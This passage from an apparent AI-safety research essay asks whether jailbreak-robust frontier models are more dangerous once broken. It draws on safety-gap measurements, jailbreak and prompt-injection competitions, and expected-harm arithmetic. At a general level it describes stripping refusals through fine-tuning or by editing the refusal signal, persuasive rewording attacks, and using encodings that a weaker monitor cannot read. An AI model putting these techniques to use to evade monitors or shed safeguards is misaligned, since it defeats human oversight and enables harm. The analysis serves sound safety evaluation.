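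The attackers would need time to tune each jailbreak on practice tasks before the real test. Otherwise a low score may only mean that the attack was badly adapted. About 300 tasks would bring the margin of error on a pass-or-fail score below six points, small enough to detect a moderate loss.

To learn why agents lose ability, researchers could vary task length while keeping the difficulty of each step fixed, then vary the difficulty while keeping the length fixed. They should also run the same tasks with and without a way for the agent to check its work. If checking removes most of a large loss, that loss would hinder hackers much less than someone planning a biological experiment.

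Finally, the test should include people who use the jailbroken model one question at a time and put the steps together themselves. If they finish tasks that the jailbroken agent cannot, a developer should not treat the agent's failures as protection against skilled attackers. Cybersecurity is the easiest place to start, because researchers can set up isolated networks where an attack either works or fails without harming anyone.

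## Are the most robust models also the most dangerous once broken?

The hardest models to jailbreak are also among the most capable. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the two that withstood attack, and the cost of an attack varied more than a hundredfold between models. Jailbreaking either could well do more harm than jailbreaking a less capable, poorly guarded model.

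If the most robust models are also the most dangerous once broken, robustness itself could be the cause. Developers would then make each failure worse whenever they strengthened a safeguard. But developers may also put their best safeguards on the models that could do the most damage. In that case, the danger comes from the model's ability and would be there without the safeguard.

The evidence suggests that what an attacker gets from a jailbroken model depends mainly on how capable the model is. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, though some took minutes to find and others took hours. It reports that with these jailbreaks, models give forbidden information about as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. However, the institute was looking for jailbreaks that keep answers this accurate, so its finding doesn't cover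 the cruder ones that most people would use.

A small comparison in FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* shows that robustness and knowledge can vary separately. The researchers asked four models harmless questions about weapons-relevant chemistry, then turned the questions into dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on harmless questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
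|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

OpenAI's o1 refused far more often than GPT-4o but had about as much knowledge, so the two would be about equally dangerous with their safeguards removed. The three models that mostly refused differed by up to 30 points in their knowledge scores. These are four old models, and refusing a plain request is easier than resisting a jailbreak, but the results show why we can't judge from a refusal rate how bad a failure would be.

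### The safety gap in open-weight models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous ability refusal training holds back in models of different sizes. They used Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion. For each model, they estimated

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

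Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. The researchers counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so a tendency to refuse would not lower its score. Compliance is the share of harmful requests the model answers, as measured by the StrongREJECT grader. To test compliance, the researchers wrote 1,111 new requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, because existing sets mostly cover ordinary crime.

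They then removed the refusals, either by fine-tuning a model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers or by editing out its internal signal for refusal. The *safety gap* is the difference in effective dangerous capability before and after the refusals are removed.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons. Without safeguards, models complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed their accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If these two models both complied 95% of the time, their effective dangerous capability (accuracy multiplied by compliance rate) would be about 0.52 and 0.81.

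The gap widened with size in both families, mainly because larger models know more. Better refusals can't explain much of the widening, because nearly all the original models already scored below 0.05 and had little room to improve. Anyone who tested only the original models would have found the small and large ones about equally safe.

The main concern is how capable a model is without its safeguards. A wide gap between the guarded and unguarded versions is not a bad sign in itself. Llama 3.3 70B's gap is narrower only because its guarded version was already more dangerous, complying with many more harmful requests than the other original models. A developer could reduce the gap to zero by releasing a model with no safeguards.

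The usefulness of an altered model also depends on the method used to remove its refusals. On 100 harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned models' answers were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', with smaller losses in larger models. Editing out the refusal signal left quality about the same. The multiple-choice scores did not show this difference, so the estimate probably overstates how much help a fine-tuned model would give. An attacker can avoid the loss by editing the model instead, although the researchers lacked the hardware to try this on the 405-billion-parameter model.

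The estimate has other weaknesses:

- It combines accuracy on harmless questions with compliance on harmful ones. If a model answers harmful questions less accurately, the estimate is too high.
- It gives credit for guessing. With 95% compliance, a model that knew nothing would have a "dangerous capability" of 0.24. Correcting for guesses would cut the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 55% to 40% and the largest's from 85% to 80%, so the largest would know twice as much instead of about one and a half times as much.
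- It covers two families with fairly light safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test models whose developers had tried to make them resistant to tampering.

The first two weaknesses affect the size of the gap more than its direction. The gap would be wider for larger models under almost any measure that gives weight to knowledge, as long as refusals remain easy to remove.

### Capability does not bring robustness by itself

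The UK AI Security Institute has not found greater capability to be the main reason models have become more robust. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough to refuse. The expert work needed to jailbreak a model has risen from ten minutes to more than seven hours, which Davies credits to targeted investment by companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training.

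The best evidence for this comes from attacks on a single model. The institute needed about five hours to get it to help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. General ability can't explain this thirtyfold difference, because the model was the same in both cases. The developer had put more work into safeguards against biological misuse.

Comparisons across models give similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition run by the company Gray Swan AI and the institute, in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules while working as agents. The institute then compared the models' robustness to a selection of the attacks with their GPQA scores, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). For example, OpenAI's o3-mini and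 o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness.

A later competition gave almost the same result. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success across 13 models, which again accounts for about 10% of the variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Robustness did rise with capability within the Claude 4.5 family, where attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Haiku, 1.0% on Sonnet and 0.5% on Opus. But Anthropic may also have trained its larger models to be more robust, so this doesn't show that capability was the cause.

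With only thirteen models, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the relationship could be stronger than it appears. The attacks in this competition were instructions hidden in emails, web pages or code to hijack someone else's agent. A model that resists those may still help a user who asks for something dangerous.

Greater capability can even make a model easier to attack. The institute points out that an attacker can use a language or encoding that the main model understands but a weaker monitoring model does not. The time needed for an attack also didn't keep rising as models improved. According to The Decoder, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours in 2026. GPT-5.5 is much newer than the model that had taken seven hours. The two tests covered different subjects, and the institute's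 attackers have become more skilled, so the times aren't strictly comparable.

A newer model can be less robust than the one it replaces. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then added the later Fable 5.1. Each model faced 7,826 harmful requests under two automated attacks. One reworded the request persuasively in a single attempt, and the other used the model's responses to search for a wording that worked. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

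| Success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Automated search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks, cybersecurity requests only | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from answering less often. It responded to 56% of the prompts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the prompts each model answered, the automated search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, a modest difference. The gap for persuasive rewording remained large, at 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

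Franco used a different, newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could have raised the attacks' success rates. But a better attacker should have helped with both methods, and the difference between the target models was much larger for persuasion. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size. The study also left out the filters and monitoring that surround a deployed product.

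The cybersecurity results support the idea that safeguards are strongest where a model is most dangerous. Fable 5.1 was the least robust of the three overall, but on cybersecurity, where its family's abilities cause the most concern, attacks succeeded about an eighth as often as on Opus 4.8. Its worst results were on subjects such as psychological manipulation and white-collar crime. A developer that protects the dangerous subjects first would produce this pattern even if the model's general robustness got worse.

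### Comparing a fragile model with a robust one

Whether a robust, capable model is more dangerous overall depends on the task. Suppose that attackers break model A 20% of the time and model B 1% of the time. These rates are invented, but the models' abilities after a jailbreak can come from Zhu and colleagues, whose jailbroken models averaged 40.8% across five tests for Haiku 4.5 and 76.5% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. If each score is the chance of getting one step right, and harm occurs only when every step is right, then

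expected harm = chance of a jailbreak × (chance of getting a step right)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of steps and a completed task does one unit of harm.

| Steps in the task | Expected harm from A | Expected harm from B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.0077 | A is 11 times higher |
| 4 | 0.0055 | 0.0034 | A is 1.6 times higher |
| 5 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | B is 1.2 times higher |
| 10 | 0.000026 | 0.00069 | B is 27 times higher |

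On a one-step task, A is more dangerous because attackers break it twenty times as often as B. On a ten-step task, B is more dangerous even though attackers break it less often, because a jailbroken B finishes about 7% of the time and a jailbroken A almost never does. A is more dangerous on tasks of up to four steps, and B is more dangerous from five steps on.

This result depends heavily on nobody correcting mistakes. If the attacker catches and fixes 80% of them, A's chance of getting a step right rises to 88% and B's to 95%. On the ten-step task, A is then about nine times as dangerous as B, because both models now finish often enough that the difference in their chances of being jailbroken matters most. A robust model's extra ability therefore adds most to the danger in long tasks where mistakes are hard to notice.

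Persistent attackers shift the comparison the other way. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of breaking B at least once and is almost certain to break A. Even on a one-step task, expected harm per attacker is then higher for B (0.48) than for A (0.41). In practice, attempts are not independent, and a developer can ban an account long before the hundredth. Still, a low success rate per attempt gives much less protection if the developer lets people keep trying.

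Real steps vary in difficulty and aren't independent, so the numbers are useful for showing how the ranking can change, but not for estimating how dangerous any actual model is.

### Strengthening the safeguards on one model

None of this is a reason to weaken B's safeguards. Cutting the chance of a jailbreak from 1% to 0.5% also halves the expected harm, however long the task is. The harm from each successful jailbreak would have to double to cancel that benefit. That could happen only if getting past the stronger safeguard left the attacker with a much more useful model, and there is no evidence that it does.

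A stronger safeguard can raise the average harm per successful jailbreak by stopping the least skilled attackers. Suppose 90 amateurs and 10 experts break a model, and each amateur does 1 unit of harm and each expert 50. Total harm is 590 units, or 5.9 per jailbreak. The developer then adds a safeguard that stops all the amateurs and half the experts. The remaining five jailbreaks do 50 units each, more than eight times the old average, but total harm falls to 250. Someone who studied only the successful jailbreaks could wrongly conclude that the safeguard had made the model more dangerous.

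Attacks that get through a strong safeguard may also work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that had worked on one model also worked on others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the rest. None of those that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. If jailbreaks behave the same way, an attacker who breaks the most robust model may also have a way into many others. This adds less harm than it might seem to, because most of those models were easier to break anyway.

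### Safeguards as a reason to release stronger models

Better safeguards can increase expected harm if they lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company's current model has a 5% chance of being jailbroken and would do 20 units of harm if it were, so expected harm is 1 unit. With better safeguards, the company releases a new model that has a 2% chance of being jailbroken but would do 100 units of harm. Expected harm doubles to 2 units, even though the new model is harder to break. To keep expected harm at 1 unit, the company would have to reduce the chance to 1%.

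Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example of safeguards making a release possible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Anthropic at first considered the model too dangerous to release. According to Axios, the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient and limited access to a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it released a public version with new safeguards. Anthropic said this version was more capable than any model it had made generally available (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*). It also warned that, without safeguards, people could use Fable 5's abilities to cause serious damage (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*).

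Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a difference in ability cannot explain why the public got only Fable 5. This is good evidence that safeguards determined who got access.

The explanation is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. Competition or commercial pressure might have led to a public release anyway, perhaps with worse protection. The explanation also comes from the company, and one release can't show how often developers reason this way. A better test would compare companies' release decisions before and after they had stronger safeguards, including decisions to delay or cancel a model. Companies rarely publish enough about those decisions to do this.

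Even if safeguards lead developers to release more capable models, the releases may be worthwhile. Legitimate users benefit from them, and so do defenders who use them to find flaws in their own software. The UK AI Security Institute expects dangerous abilities to become cheaper for other developers to reproduce, so keeping one model private would not keep its abilities scarce for long. Strong safeguards on the leading models can still give defenders time to prepare, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", but a jailbreak soon after release would give attackers the dangerous abilities before defenders were ready.

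### When robustness leads to misplaced trust

Robustness can also increase harm by changing how people treat a model after its release. A developer might exempt more customers from its classifiers, or a company might connect the model to sensitive systems and check its work less often. The safeguard still works in these cases, but if it fails, the model has more opportunities to do damage.

Tests of guarded models can encourage this. In the safety gap experiments, the guarded versions of small and large models looked about equally safe, although the large ones had much greater underlying capabilities. FAR.AI therefore recommends that developers publish both a model's dangerous abilities without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. When it reviewed companies' reports on models such as o1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, it found that OpenAI had given both kinds of result for o1, Anthropic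 had tested only versions that seldom refuse, and Google had tested only the guarded model. Those models are old and the companies may report more now, but estimating expected harm still requires both results.

People can also trust a new model because the previous version was robust. A business that had tested Fable 5 against persuasive rewording would have measured an attack success rate of 0.42%. If it then moved to Fable 5.1 without testing again, Franco's results suggest it would have underestimated the rate about eighteenfold. Some of that difference may be due to the newer attacking model, but a real attacker could use that model too.
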